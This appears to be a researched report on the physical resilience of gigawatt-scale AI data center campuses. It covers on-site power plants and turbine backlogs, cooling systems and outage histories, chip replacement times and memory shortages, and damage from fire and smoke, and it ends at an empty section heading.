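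Many data center owners still buy generators. Cummins, a large engine maker, attributed record results in early 2026 partly to demand for data center backup, according to the trade magazine Equipment World. Such sales figures do not separate training sites from cloud sites, so it is unclear how many AI campuses lack full backup.

The case for leaving out backup is weaker for a campus that answers users' requests, because its users lose the service at once unless another campus can take over. The case also depends on outages being short and rare. If a war interrupted grid power for a few hours every week, generators would be much more useful. They would still help very little after the loss of a substation, since two days of diesel would have saved only two days of computing in the earlier example where full recovery took 32 months.

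### Campuses with their own power plants

Developers have turned to on-site generation mainly because they can't get enough grid power in time. *Denser Racks and Grid Delays Force an Infrastructure Rethink* (Saxena, 2026) describes a campus whose developer built a 300-megawatt gas turbine plant while waiting for more grid capacity. The plant and the grid together supply the campus's first 1.2 gigawatts. Other projects operate entirely "behind the meter", generating all their electricity on site. *Power First* (Vincent, 2026) reports from an industry conference that such plants are becoming permanent infrastructure.

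Most of these plants burn natural gas. A gas turbine compresses air, burns fuel in it and uses the hot exhaust to spin a generator. The largest models produce several hundred megawatts each. A combined-cycle plant also uses the exhaust heat to make steam for a second turbine, which yields more electricity from the same gas. Aeroderivative turbines are smaller and based on jet engines, and some fit on trailers. Tom's Hardware describes data centers running on engines that once powered Boeing 767s.

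Gas engines resemble car engines and usually produce between 2 and 20 megawatts each, so a large campus needs dozens or hundreds. *From Backup to Prime Time* (Ross, 2026) reports that one developer plans to run a new data center on a fleet of them. Fuel cells make electricity through a chemical reaction instead of combustion. Mughees and colleagues discuss a hydrogen-fed type that reaches full output within seconds and could replace diesel backup, but only at a scale of tens of megawatts.

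These plants must also follow a load that can change within seconds as computing jobs start and stop. Mughees and colleagues give combined-cycle plants a ramp rate of 8 to 20 megawatts a minute, so a 200-megawatt change would take at least ten minutes, and batteries have to make up the difference in the meantime. The wider grid absorbs much of this variation for a campus connected to it, but an unconnected campus needs batteries even in normal operation. Losing them could force the owner to limit computing even if every turbine still worked.

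### How long new machines take

Three companies supply most large gas turbines, and all of them quote waits of years:

- Siemens Energy's lead times run to three years or more, according to Penrod (2026), in *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*. Argus' *Data centers drive US gas turbine backlog* (2026) quotes one of its American sales executives as filling orders for 2030 and 2031.
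- Mitsubishi Power's head for Europe, the Middle East and Africa put delivery times at five years in S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026).
- GE Vernova sold several delivery slots for 2032 in the third quarter of 2026, according to Ehsan (2026), in *AI Data Centers Have Driven Gas Turbine Prices Up 50%*.

The turbine makers' order backlogs are consistent with these dates. *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars* (Jaffe, 2026) lists backlogs of 116 gigawatts for GE Vernova, 69 for Siemens and 35 for Mitsubishi. Wood Mackenzie, cited by the law firm Foley, puts worldwide manufacturing capacity at 60 to 70 gigawatts a year. Even if the three companies had all of that capacity, they would need more than three years to clear their combined backlog. GE Vernova's own figures suggest a longer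 wait. Its backlog had risen to 122 gigawatts by October, and it shipped 5 gigawatts in the quarter. At that pace, clearing the backlog would take six years.

These waits may shorten. *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market* (Patel, 2026) reports that an Italian manufacturer is coming back to compete with the big three, which are also expanding production. GE Vernova's chief executive told investors in October that orders and reservations had slowed, according to Martucci (2026), in *GE Vernova in $9B deal to buy high-voltage manufacturer*. A few months earlier, Siemens Energy had said it saw no slowdown, S&P Global reported. Fewer new orders would help later buyers, but the manufacturers would still have years of existing orders to fill. Foley also points to shortages of skilled workers and of parts for the hot section, where the burning gas meets the turbine blades. These shortages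 could also delay repairs to a damaged turbine.

Paying more can only partly shorten the wait for replacement turbines. Wood Mackenzie expects turbines to reach $600 per kilowatt by the end of 2027, or $600 million for a gigawatt. A stopped campus loses that much in a month, so its owner could afford to outbid most buyers, but another buyer would have to give up its factory slots. Tom's Hardware reports that one developer paid $25 million just to reserve a place in the queue.

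Diesel generators arrive sooner than large turbines, though estimates vary and several come from sources with a financial interest. Koppelman, Daldrup and colleagues report waits of up to 107 weeks at Caterpillar, Cummins and Rolls-Royce, but their publisher's investment arm held shares in Generac, a competitor. In Data Center Frontier's *Generators, Gas, and Grid Strategy*, Generac quotes 30 to 35 weeks for an open-frame generator and under 50 for a packaged unit. Global Power Supply's *Generator Lead Times in 2026* gives 12 to 26 weeks for models up to 400 kilowatts, but a campus would need thousands of those. One to two years is a reasonable range for 3-megawatt units. Some manufacturers make both gas engines and diesel generators, and waits for gas engines are probably closer to those for diesel generators than to those for large turbines.

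### What an independent campus still depends on

A public substation failure can't cut power to a campus that has no grid connection. The campus still needs its own transformers and switchgear, often including step-up transformers, which are as slow to replace as the substation's. A turbine also needs a battery or a small diesel generator to start when the rest of the site has no power.

The gas supply is the larger new dependency. A gigawatt campus burns about 5.7 million cubic metres of gas a day if its plant converts 40 percent of the fuel's energy into electricity. Storing even a few days' worth on site would require a large liquefied gas plant, so most campuses depend on continuous delivery by pipeline. Some turbines can switch to diesel, but the campus would then need as many tanker deliveries as one running on backup generators. Steel pipe is a standard product, and crews can usually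 repair a broken pipeline within days or weeks. An interruption in the gas supply would therefore stop a campus suddenly, but probably for much less time than the loss of its turbines.

A large turbine damaged beyond repair could take longer to replace than a transformer, because a new turbine takes three to six years. However, turbines have more substitutes. An owner can fill the gap with rented trailer-mounted units, gas engines or a used turbine of another make, provided the voltage and controls can be adapted. A replacement transformer must match the original much more closely. But rented units are also scarce, and replacing several hundred megawatts with small machines would take a large share of what is available.

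### Many small units or a few large ones

The size of a campus's generators affects how it loses power when some of them fail. Two hypothetical campuses each need 1,000 megawatts and have no grid connection. One has five 250-megawatt turbines, including a spare. The other has 112 gas engines of 10 megawatts each, including 12 spares. In this example, each unit is out of service 5 percent of the time, independently of the others.

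The campus with turbines falls short whenever two or more are out, which happens about 2.3 percent of the time, and then loses at least a quarter of its power. The campus with engines falls short only when more than 12 are out, which happens less than 1 percent of the time, and it then usually loses only a percent or two of its power. It also needs less than half as much spare capacity, 120 megawatts against 250. Its owner can afford to keep complete engines in storage, while a spare turbine would tie up $150 million at Wood Mackenzie's projected price.

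Small units have drawbacks. A hundred engines need more maintenance and connections than five turbines, and they usually burn more gas than a combined-cycle plant for the same output. The calculation assumes that units fail separately, but an interrupted gas supply would stop all of them, and a fire could damage several that stand close together. The benefit therefore depends partly on how the owner spreads them across the site.

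On-site generation protects a campus best when the plant and the grid can each supply the full load. If a hypothetical 1,000-megawatt campus draws 750 megawatts from the grid and generates the other 250, losing the grid leaves it with at most a quarter of its power, and only if its plant can keep voltage and frequency steady on its own. If the owner later obtains a full grid connection and expands the plant to 1,000 megawatts, the campus could lose either supply for months and still run every hall, as long as the equipment that distributes power inside the site survives.

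## Chillers, cooling towers and coolant loops

If the cooling plant stops, a campus can lose its computing within minutes even if it still has power. Much of the plant has to be outdoors because it releases heat to the air, and no hall can run at full load without it. But the plant consists of many fairly small machines, most of which a factory can replace within a year. When cooling fails, the chips normally shut down before the heat ruins them.

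### Air-cooled and liquid-cooled halls

In an air-cooled hall, fans in the servers pull cool air in at the front of each rack and blow it out hot at the back. Air handlers, which are cabinets containing fans and a coil filled with cold water, cool the hot air and recirculate it. Some halls also draw in outside air when the weather is cool, which can bring in smoke if there is a fire nearby.

Equinix's *The Infrastructure Behind AI* (2026) describes how the coolant distribution unit in a liquid-cooled hall pumps liquid through a separate branch to each rack, with sensors and valves that control its temperature and pressure. The coolant flows through cold plates, which usually cover only the hottest components. *Resiliency considerations with direct liquid cooling* (Davis and Bizo, 2023), a report for the data center advisory group Uptime Institute, estimates that these components give off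 70 to 80 percent of a server's heat. Air removes the rest, so most liquid-cooled halls also need air handlers and can overheat if either system fails.

Air handlers cool a shared room, so when one fails, the others can partly compensate. A liquid-cooled rack gets coolant only through its own pipes. Davis and Bizo warn that a single fault in a liquid system therefore tends to stop more computers than a fault in an air system. In 2023 they found no agreed industry standard for making liquid systems fault-tolerant.

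In most designs, heat from either kind of hall ends up in water that a chiller cools. In the chiller, a refrigerant boils at low pressure and absorbs heat from the water. A compressor squeezes the vapour until it is hotter than the outside air or the tower water, so it gives up its heat and condenses. The liquid then passes through a valve that lowers its pressure, and the cycle repeats.

A chiller has a compressor, so it can make water much colder than the outside air. A cooling tower can also cool water below the air temperature, because evaporation absorbs heat, but it works less well in humid weather. A dry cooler has no compressor and evaporates nothing, so its water always leaves a little warmer than the outside air.

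### The scale of a gigawatt's heat

Engineers in the United States measure cooling capacity in tons of refrigeration. One ton is the cooling that a short ton of ice provides if it melts over a day, or about 3.5 kilowatts. A campus that gives off a gigawatt of heat needs:

**1,000,000 kW ÷ 3.517 kW per ton ≈ 284,000 tons**

If all the heat passes through large chillers of 1,500 tons each, the campus needs about 190 of them. Each chiller removes about half a percent of the heat, whereas each of four 250-MVA transformers carries a quarter of the power. Losing one chiller would therefore have little effect, but a fault in a pipe, set of pumps, control system or power supply that many chillers share could be serious.

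A campus that uses cooling towers also needs a great deal of water. Evaporating a litre absorbs about 2.45 megajoules, so if evaporation removes all the heat, the campus uses:

**1,000 MJ per second × 86,400 seconds ÷ 2.45 MJ per litre ≈ 35 million litres a day**

Cooling towers that remove one gigawatt of heat evaporate about 35 million litres of water a day, enough to fill 14 Olympic swimming pools. A plant that combines chillers with towers evaporates more because the electricity driving the compressors also becomes heat. If the compressors draw a sixth as much power as the heat they remove, evaporation rises to about 41 million litres a day. Operators also regularly drain some of the water to stop minerals building up. Vogt and Kollars write in a Modern War Institute article that some larger data centers use up to 5 million gallons (19 million litres) a day.

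Tankers could not realistically replace a lost water supply. Delivering 35 million litres a day would take nearly 1,200 loads of 30,000 litres, about six times as many as delivering the diesel for full backup power. A campus that relies on evaporative cooling needs a working water main, wells or a reservoir. One with dry coolers or air-cooled chillers recirculates the same water and needs very little more.

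### How long a hall can run without cooling

Ride-through time, as Davis and Bizo define it, is the worst-case time between a loss of cooling and the interruption of computing. Any cold water still in the pipes and tanks provides some of this time by absorbing heat:

**ride-through time = mass of water × specific heat × permitted temperature rise ÷ power**

Suppose a hall gives off 100 megawatts, its cooling system holds 1,000 cubic metres of water and the water can safely warm by 10°C. A cubic metre weighs 1,000 kilograms, and warming a kilogram by one degree takes about 4,186 joules, so:

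**1,000,000 kg × 4,186 J/(kg·°C) × 10°C ÷ 100,000,000 W ≈ 419 seconds, or about 7 minutes**

That is enough time to restart a chiller but not to repair one. In February 2026 the manufacturer Carrier introduced a chiller of more than 3 megawatts that returns to full cooling less than three minutes after power is interrupted, according to BriefGlance's *Carrier's New Chiller Addresses Data Center Cooling Reliability Concerns* (2026). The same hall would need about 8,600 cubic metres of water to run for an hour without chillers, and a gigawatt campus would need ten times as much.

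The seven minutes also depend on pumps that keep the water moving. If the pumps stop, the chips' heat goes only into the metal and coolant around them. *Job Class Thermal Intent Aware Liquid Cooling Allocation for AI Data Centers* (2026) gives a heat capacity of 12,000 joules per degree for an eight-chip server, including its cold plates and the coolant inside. At an assumed 10 kilowatts, the server would warm by about 0.8°C a second and use up a 25-degree margin in half a minute. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026), which concerns computers in space, includes a similar calculation for a 5-kilowatt module, in which the same margin lasts about a minute.

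These estimates treat the whole server as one block of material, but the chip heats up faster than the metal around it. Vertiv's *Why your liquid cooling investment needs dedicated power protection* warns that a powerful chip can reach its temperature limit in under a second. Vertiv sells power protection equipment, but the physics supports its general point that a liquid-cooled hall has only seconds once the flow stops.

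*Why the seconds after failure matter to data centre cooling* (Wild, 2026) describes a simulation of a complete loss of grid power by engineers at the consultancy Cundall. With no UPS for the cooling equipment and no tank of chilled water, temperatures passed the industry's recommended limits within seconds. Putting the pumps and fans on a UPS helped somewhat. Adding a tank helped far more, and kept the water reaching the coolant distribution units in the liquid-cooled design within limits throughout. In a live site test, water temperatures came within 0.2°C of the model's.

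Wild reports that when a chiller restarts, the water returning from a hot hall can raise the pressure inside it so much that it shuts down again within minutes. A short interruption can therefore become a long one even though nothing has broken.

### Why the chips usually survive

AI chips measure their own temperature and respond to overheating in stages. According to a user's summary in *Nvidia-smi GPU T.Limit/ GPU Shutdown T.Limit Temp*, a discussion on Nvidia's developer forum, software slows the chip first. If the chip keeps warming, the hardware slows it further, and at a still higher temperature the chip shuts off to avoid damage.

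Losing cooling normally disables a hall without destroying it, because the chips soon slow down or shut off, drawing less power and giving off less heat or none. The shutdown has to be automatic because, according to calculations in the study of orbital data centers, hardware must cut the power within a few seconds at most, too soon for an operator to move the work elsewhere first.

Vertiv notes that other components, including memory, power regulators and storage, may lack equivalent safeguards and suffer from prolonged heat. In DCD's *How liquid cooling impacts uptime thinking*, an instructor at the trade publication's training arm says that even a very brief loss of water flow could cause permanent damage. Leaks are a separate risk because most cold plates carry water-based coolant close to live electronics. A broken pipe inside a hall could therefore ruin hardware that would have survived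 a stopped chiller.

### Cooling outages in peacetime

Operators' published accounts of cooling failures can be used to test how well this protection works. On 7 May 2026, several cooling units failed at once in an Amazon Web Services data center in the United States, according to InfoQ's *Coinbase Postmortem Reveals How a Localized AWS Failure Triggered a Multi-Hour Trading Outage* (2026). Servers shut down automatically to protect the hardware, according to Amazon's updates, reproduced in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). Cooling took about 21 hours to return to its earlier capacity, and most of the affected servers then came back. A small number were still not working six hours later, when Amazon closed the incident without explaining why they had not recovered.

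In July 2026, cooling failed at a Dutch data center that Google Cloud uses but another company runs (Google Cloud, 2026). The hall reached 44°C about two hours later. Some machines shut down automatically, and Google's engineers shut down the others they could reach. Cooling recovered in under five hours, but services were disrupted for 14 hours and 55 minutes because staff had to restart network equipment, storage and servers in order and check each one. All the affected customer systems recovered.

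In August 2026, fluctuations in the grid supply damaged chillers at a data center in Phoenix. phoenixNAP's *Higher ambient temperature in the Phoenix DC* (2026) reports that crews had one chiller running by 7:45 the next morning and a third by mid-afternoon. phoenixNAP, a tenant, had its services back about 19 hours after the fluctuations. 1GServers (2026), another tenant, reports that a crane delivered a temporary chiller with its own generator, while staff set up portable coolers and fans indoors. The operator replaced chiller parts and some breakers, but neither tenant reports losing servers to the heat.

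In November 2025 several chillers failed at the data center that serves the derivatives exchange CME, and trading stopped for more than ten hours. Energy Connects' *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says* (2025) reports that the site had power throughout. Staff had made mistakes when preparing the cooling towers for freezing weather, and CME said the first attempts to fix the problem made it worse.

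Research computing centers do work closer to that of AI campuses, and their outages have been short. Latif's *SDCC Cooling Outage in CDCE on 6/15/21* (2021) describes a failure at Brookhaven National Laboratory in which software shut down the computers about two hours after the cooling failed. Engineers repaired the cooling 90 minutes later and then switched the machines back on. In 2025, a UPS failure stopped all the chillers and pumps in another Brookhaven hall, and staff shut down computers and restarted them after the cooling returned, according to the laboratory's *Time Meeting 9-02-2025* (2025). CHTC's *[HPC] Down nodes due to cooling outage* (2026) records that a University of Wisconsin cluster lost most of its machines to a cooling outage one morning in August 2026 and had them back that afternoon.

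The clearest hardware loss in these accounts is a single optical module, a small plug-in part that connects a network cable to a switch. Storm Server Hosting reports that the failed module kept one server offline for about 17 hours after a cooling failure.

Most of these halls were air-cooled and had far less power per rack than an AI campus. The closest equivalent is an outage in early 2026, when winter weather disrupted the liquid cooling at a large AI campus and took several buildings offline for days. Tom's Hardware later reported that two buildings there were running AI work. Operators have reasons not to publicise damaged equipment, so small losses may be more common than their reports suggest. If many chips were destroyed, the loss would be much harder to hide, because replacing them would cost far more than repairing the cooling.

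Several of the failures disabled units that were supposed to back each other up. ITPro's *Google shut down data centre due to multiple cooling failures* reports that multiple redundant cooling systems failed together at a Google data center during the London heatwave of July 2022, and engineers powered down machines to prevent damage.

### Chips that need fewer chillers

Newer chips can accept warmer coolant, which lets a campus send more of its heat straight to the outside air. Lenovo Press describes a version of Nvidia's GB300 system that accepts water at up to 35°C and may not need chillers. In January 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the system's successor, Vera Rubin, could run on water at 45°C and that data centers would need no chillers for it.

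Whether that holds depends on the climate. In Masanet's calculation, a dry cooler supplies 45°C coolant in 40°C air, a gap of five degrees. With the same gap, 35°C coolant requires outside air no warmer than 30°C. Vera Rubin could then run without chillers all year in northern Europe, but not in the hottest parts of the Gulf, where summer afternoons go well above 40°C. An owner there could install chillers to run only during those hours, or spray water on the dry coolers to cool the air around them.

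Air-cooled components still need colder water. If they produce 20 to 30 percent of the heat on a one-gigawatt campus, as they do in the servers Davis and Bizo describe, the campus needs 38 to 57 chillers instead of 190. The newest racks probably need even fewer, because liquid removes more of their heat.

Chips that tolerate warm coolant can also keep running longer in an emergency. If an owner normally supplies water at 30°C to chips that accept 45°C, the water can warm by 15 degrees before the chips have to slow down. The 100-megawatt hall with 1,000 cubic metres of water would then last more than ten minutes instead of seven. An owner who runs the water at 45°C all the time saves electricity but gives up this reserve.

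A campus without chillers is easier to repair because dry coolers are simple machines. But it still depends on its pumps and coolant distribution units, and its dry coolers have to stand in the open.

### Replacing the plant

Worldwide lead times for chillers, air handlers and cooling towers are about 20 to 43 weeks, according to the construction consultancy Linesight's survey of equipment suppliers in the second quarter of 2026 (*Supply chain*, 2026). The range for cooling equipment in the United States and Canada is narrower, and lead times there have been largely stable.

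| Equipment | Wait in the US and Canada, early 2026 | Temporary substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Chillers | About 26–40 weeks | Rental chillers |
| Cooling towers | About 26–40 weeks | Air-cooled rental chillers, which need no tower |
| Air handlers | About 24 weeks | Portable coolers and fans |
| Prefabricated cooling modules | About 38 weeks | Rental chillers, pumps and heat exchangers |
| Pumps | No separate figure | Rental pumps |
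| Coolant distribution units | No separate figure | Rental pumps and heat exchangers, if they suit the coolant |

Factories also assemble coolant distribution units as complete packages, so these probably take about as long as prefabricated modules, which take 38 weeks. Standard pumps should arrive sooner. A stock air-cooled chiller may be ready in days, according to CFM Distributors' *Factory Lead Times* (2026), but stock chillers are usually much smaller than the ones a gigawatt campus uses.

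Rental chillers can restore some cooling while the owner waits for replacements. Trane (2026) offers data centers rental chillers of up to 550 tons, or about 2 megawatts, as well as pumps and heat exchangers. Three of these chillers can replace one 1,500-ton machine, and renting that many is routine. Cooling a 100-megawatt hall would take 52, which might be possible with several suppliers and a few weeks of work on pipes and cables. A gigawatt would take 517, which is unrealistic, especially if other campuses need rental chillers at the same time. The chillers also need electricity, so they are little use to a campus that has lost its substation too.

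An owner with no spares or substitutes would need 9 to 12 months to restore full cooling after losing its chillers, assuming the same three months of other work as in the earlier examples. The same method gave 13 months for switchgear and 32 for a main transformer. If a campus loses all three, new chillers will probably be ready before the new transformers, so cooling will not determine when the campus fully recovers.

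Replacing an entire plant might take longer, because 190 large chillers is a very large order. Linesight found that a growing share of suppliers were already running close to capacity, although more than 80 percent were investing in new or larger factories. As long as the pipes and pumps work, though, the owner can restore computing as the chillers arrive, with every six or so cooling another 30 megawatts. The surviving equipment can also do more in cold weather.

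Cooling equipment is exposed and necessary, but not especially hard to replace. Losing it can stop a data hall faster than losing the grid connection, because backup generators can replace grid power but not a broken chiller. The stoppage would probably last hours or days if crews can repair the equipment or rent substitutes, and up to about a year if they have to order most of it from factories.

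## The chip halls and the network inside them

The racks make up about two thirds of a campus's cost, but in 2026 replacements usually arrive sooner than a large transformer. Operators can also reuse surviving racks in another building, which is hardly possible with a substation or a cooling plant.

### What a hall holds

Each rack of Nvidia's Vera Rubin system holds 72 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computing, so a gigawatt campus with 3,557 racks would have about 256,000 GPUs. Each GPU has stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside it, which let it read the model's numbers quickly. General-purpose processors prepare the data, solid-state drives store files, and power shelves and coolant pipes serve the whole rack. Epoch AI's breakdown of a data center's power use also includes equipment outside the servers, such as the switches that connect them and the nodes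 that manage the work.

Copper cables connect the GPUs within a rack. Over longer distances, optical modules turn electrical signals into light and send them through glass fibre. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta connects a cluster too large for one building. One layer of switches serves each rack, a second joins racks into zones, and a third joins the zones in a building and links it to the other buildings. A message between buildings takes about 30 times as long as one within a rack, so engineers try to keep the GPUs that communicate most often close together.

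### Why one fault can stop a training run

In large-scale training, each group of GPUs works on its own share of the data and calculates how the model's parameters should change. The groups then add up their results before any of them starts the next step. Each step takes about 20 seconds in Meta's cluster. If a GPU or a cable fails, the sum is incomplete and all the other GPUs wait. In most systems, the whole job then restarts from its last checkpoint.

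Large clusters fail often, even when each part is reliable:

**time between failures in a cluster ≈ time between failures of one part ÷ number of parts**

*FFTrainer* (2025) reports that a GPU runs for about 80,000 hours, or nine years, between failures. At that rate, a cluster of 16,000 GPUs would lose one every five hours, but the paper puts the time between failures for a cluster of that size at three hours, probably because other equipment and software fail too. Of the 678 interruptions Meta recorded on a job with 32,000 GPUs, faulty GPU memory caused 23 percent, network switches and cables caused 5 percent, and cooling caused only two.

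Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes when training on 100,000 GPUs. A restart takes up to 10 minutes, which can leave as little as 44 percent of the time for training. The software has to find a replacement GPU, load the checkpoint and set up the network connections again. Setting up the connections takes about 200 seconds at this scale, compared with 17 seconds for 16,000 GPUs.

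To limit the disruption from failures, Meta divides the cluster into replicas, groups of several thousand GPUs that each hold a complete copy of the model. When a GPU fails, only its replica stops, and once repaired, that replica copies the current state of the model from the others. This cut the stall from 10 minutes to 3 and raised useful training time to 80 percent. Meta measured the stall on 98,000 GPUs but tested the effect on the model's quality on only 256, where it found no significant loss.

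Other methods rely on spare capacity or flexible software:

- ByteDance keeps standby machines that have already passed their checks. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports up to 97 percent useful time in a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs.
- Lee, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SPARe*, give each group some of the other groups' data, so that training can continue when machines fail. In simulations of up to 600,000 GPUs, this shortened training by 40 to 50 percent compared with ordinary replication, although it required two to three times the computation of a run without redundancy.
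- Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chameleon*, choose a recovery method after each fault. Training stayed within 11 percent of its normal speed, but on a cluster of only 32 processors.

Operators developed these methods for everyday faults, but the methods also help after a larger loss. Suppose a campus has ten equal halls, each running one replica, and loses two of them. The other eight can continue at about 80 percent of the earlier speed, so a run with 60 days left would take 75. If each replica is spread over several halls, the same loss removes parts of many replicas. Engineers then have to redivide the model among the surviving GPUs and convert the checkpoint to match, which might take days but requires no new equipment. Together, the surviving GPUs need enough memory for at least one full copy of the model and its training state.

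A network fault can also cut off a hall whose GPUs all still work. The hall can't contribute to the large training run until crews restore its links, but it can train a smaller model or answer users' requests if it still has an outside connection.

### What new chips cost and how long they take

Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* cites a figure of $9.1 million per Vera Rubin rack from the manufacturer Foxconn and an estimate of about $8 million from Morgan Stanley. The racks for a gigawatt would therefore cost between $28 billion and $32 billion.

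Delivery times vary widely. *What Nvidia's Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania* (Martin, 2026) quotes a director at a large reseller who tells business customers to expect to wait 8 to 12 months. Another reseller was offered some models in 12 to 16 weeks, and one manufacturer could ship a system from stock in about two weeks. The shorter waits apply to small orders, and no supplier is likely to have thousands of the newest racks in stock.

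Nvidia's factories could still make a replacement set fairly quickly. The company's revenue was $96.2 billion in one quarter of 2026, so the racks for a gigawatt are worth about one month of its sales. But other customers have already ordered that output, and Nvidia would have to make them wait. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, closely watches how the company divides its chips among customers, according to The Information's *Unpacking the Mystery of Getting Chip Allocation From Nvidia*. An important customer that lost one campus might get new racks within months, especially with government support.

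Memory is the main limit on production. Nvidia told investors that its customers' forecasts implied revenue would double the following year, but that it expected only 70 percent growth because supply was limited. CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem* reports that Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make more than 90 percent of the world's DRAM, the standard working memory in computers, and that new factories usually take several years to start production. By August 2026, manufacturers had allocated much of their 2027 capacity, according to *2027 memory capacity reportedly sold out as buyers quietly lock in supply* (Han, 2026).

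Herbst (2026) reports in *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad* that the price of a common memory chip rose from $8.70 to $48 between October 2025 and September 2026. Team Group, a Taiwanese memory company, was receiving less than its suppliers had contracted to deliver. Its chief executive expects supply to match demand in the second half of 2028 at the earliest, and SK Hynix expects the shortage to last until 2030. Both companies profit from high prices, but Nvidia, which buys memory, also expects prices to keep rising.

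Packaging also limits chip supply. Factories mount the processor and its memory stacks together on a substrate, a small board with very fine wiring, and few suppliers can do this for the largest chips. *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* (Uko, 2026) reports that Nvidia is spending billions of dollars to reserve packaging, substrate, optical and testing capacity through 2028. In November 2026, Nvidia announced agreements with more suppliers (Nvidia, 2026). These deals should help Nvidia's customers, but they may leave less capacity for companies that buy other chips.

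Waits could also get shorter. The Information mentions growing questions about a possible glut of AI chips in 2027. If that happened, owners could buy replacements from stock or from companies that had ordered too many. For now, a reasonable estimate for a large order is 8 to 12 months. With the three months of other work assumed in the earlier examples, a hall that lost its racks but kept its power and cooling would recover in 11 to 15 months. That is about as long as for switchgear and less than half as long as for a main transformer.

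Owners in China and several other countries would wait longer for replacement chips because American export controls restrict sales of the most advanced AI chips there. They have to apply for a licence, which the US government may refuse, or buy other hardware. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* calls Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 the best Chinese system and says Chinese hardware is less efficient than American hardware. A campus has a fixed supply of power, so less efficient chips would give it less computing even after every hall was running again. Herbst notes that Washington may tighten its controls, which could also subject Korean memory makers to stricter checks on their customers.

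### How quickly chips lose value

Performance per chip has improved by a factor of 1.6 a year, according to research by Epoch AI cited in ITPro's *$200 billion to build a data center?*. Over three years that comes to:

**1.6 × 1.6 × 1.6 ≈ 4.1**

An owner who lost 256,000 three-year-old GPUs could therefore match their output with about 62,000 new ones. Each replacement would cost more, since memory prices have risen and newer racks contain more hardware. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* reports Bernstein's estimate of $3.4 million for the computing hardware in a rack of Nvidia's earlier GB200 system, well under half the cost of a Vera Rubin rack. Newer racks also draw more power, so an older hall may need new busways and larger coolant pipes before it can use them.

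The financial loss depends heavily on the chips' age. Foxconn expects the hardware to lose about $7.8 billion in value a year, which implies a working life of roughly four years. On that basis, racks that cost $32 billion are worth about $8 billion after three years. The true lifetime is uncertain. Epoch AI's model puts the yearly cost of a gigawatt site at $13 billion if the hardware lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven.

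An owner whose old chips burn loses computing time until the new ones arrive, even if the new ones are much better.

### Fire, smoke and water

Fires that damage computing equipment often start outside the computer room, according to a US military guide, the Tri-Service Fire Protection Engineering Working Group's *Air Force Fire Protection Engineering Criteria and Technical Guidance for Mission Continuity* (2021). AI halls also contain fuel. *Downtime doesn't compute at AI data centers* (2025), an article by the industrial insurer FM, lists lithium-ion batteries in the racks, plastic cable trays above them, plastic partitions between aisles, and glycol, a coolant additive that can burn at high concentrations and temperatures.

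Smoke usually damages more equipment than the flames do. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Results and Insights on the Impact of Smoke on Digital Instrumentation* (2001), which describes tests at Sandia National Laboratories, cites estimates that smoke causes 90 to 95 percent of equipment losses in fires. The most immediate problem is charged soot, which collects between conductors and lets current leak between them. In one test, soot formed a visible bridge between two metal plates at 500 volts and short-circuited them within 12 minutes.

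Corrosion is slower. When plastics such as PVC cable insulation burn, they release acidic gases that corrode metal contacts, especially in humid air. The corrosion can continue for weeks after the fire, so a server that still works the next day may fail later.

Sandia's engineers also found that components with closely spaced leads failed sooner. AI boards have much finer spacing than 1990s electronics, so they may be more vulnerable, although with liquid cooling, fans pull less smoky air through them. There is little direct evidence either way. *A Literature Review of the Effects of Smoke from a Fire* (Peacock, Cleary and colleagues, 2012) found no validated and widely applicable method for ensuring that electrical equipment would survive smoke.

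Water from sprinklers or hoses can do further damage, mainly if the equipment is powered on when it gets wet. The Tri-Service guide therefore recommends that sprinklers in a computer room automatically cut the room's power. FM has tested water mist systems, which use less water than sprinklers, and also suggests gases that put out fires without harming electronics.

A sudden loss of power does much less harm. If it happens while the software is saving a checkpoint, the job may have to resume from an older one. A few worn drives and power supplies may not restart. The chips normally survive, as they did in most of the cooling outages described earlier.

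### What can be cleaned

The first steps after a fire are to disconnect the power, clear the smoke and dry the air. AXA XL Risk Consulting's *Contamination and Corrosion from Fire* (2020) recommends finishing contamination tests within 24 hours and starting to clean immediately.

Restorers often measure how much chloride the smoke has left on a surface. One guideline cited by the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, from the telecommunications research company Bellcore, recommends cleaning equipment with more than 31 micrograms per square centimetre and replacing it above 93. Two other guidelines recommend cleaning from 10 or 20 micrograms. Heat damage can also be a reason to scrap equipment, since a board with melted parts is a loss even if it carries little chloride.

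Water with detergent cleans better than organic solvents because it dissolves the salts that acids leave on metal. Sandia's engineers cleaned their own test equipment with a solvent, and the equipment never worked quite as well again. Wet boards are often salvageable too. Envista Forensics, which assesses damaged equipment, notes that specialists wash boards in de-ionized water, but wet electronics shouldn't be left to dry in a damp or warm room.

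Quick action can reportedly save 80 to 85 percent of the replacement cost, or up to $2.7 billion for a 100-megawatt hall with $3.2 billion of racks. But that percentage comes from ordinary fires, and an AI company may not trust a cleaned board in a cluster where one faulty GPU can interrupt thousands of others. Manufacturers' warranties also matter. Supermicro's *General Data Center Environmental Specifications*, for example, require air free of conductive and corrosive dust. Envista reports that restoration companies offer warranties on cleaned equipment with the manufacturers' support.

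Cleaning is also slow. If each rack has 18 computing trays, a hall with a tenth of a gigawatt campus's racks has about 6,400 trays. A team that could dismantle, wash, dry and test 100 trays a day would need two months for that hall and nearly two years for the whole campus. Cleaning therefore makes sense for one or two smoke-contaminated halls, but new racks might arrive before a team could finish cleaning a whole campus.

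### The Daejeon fire

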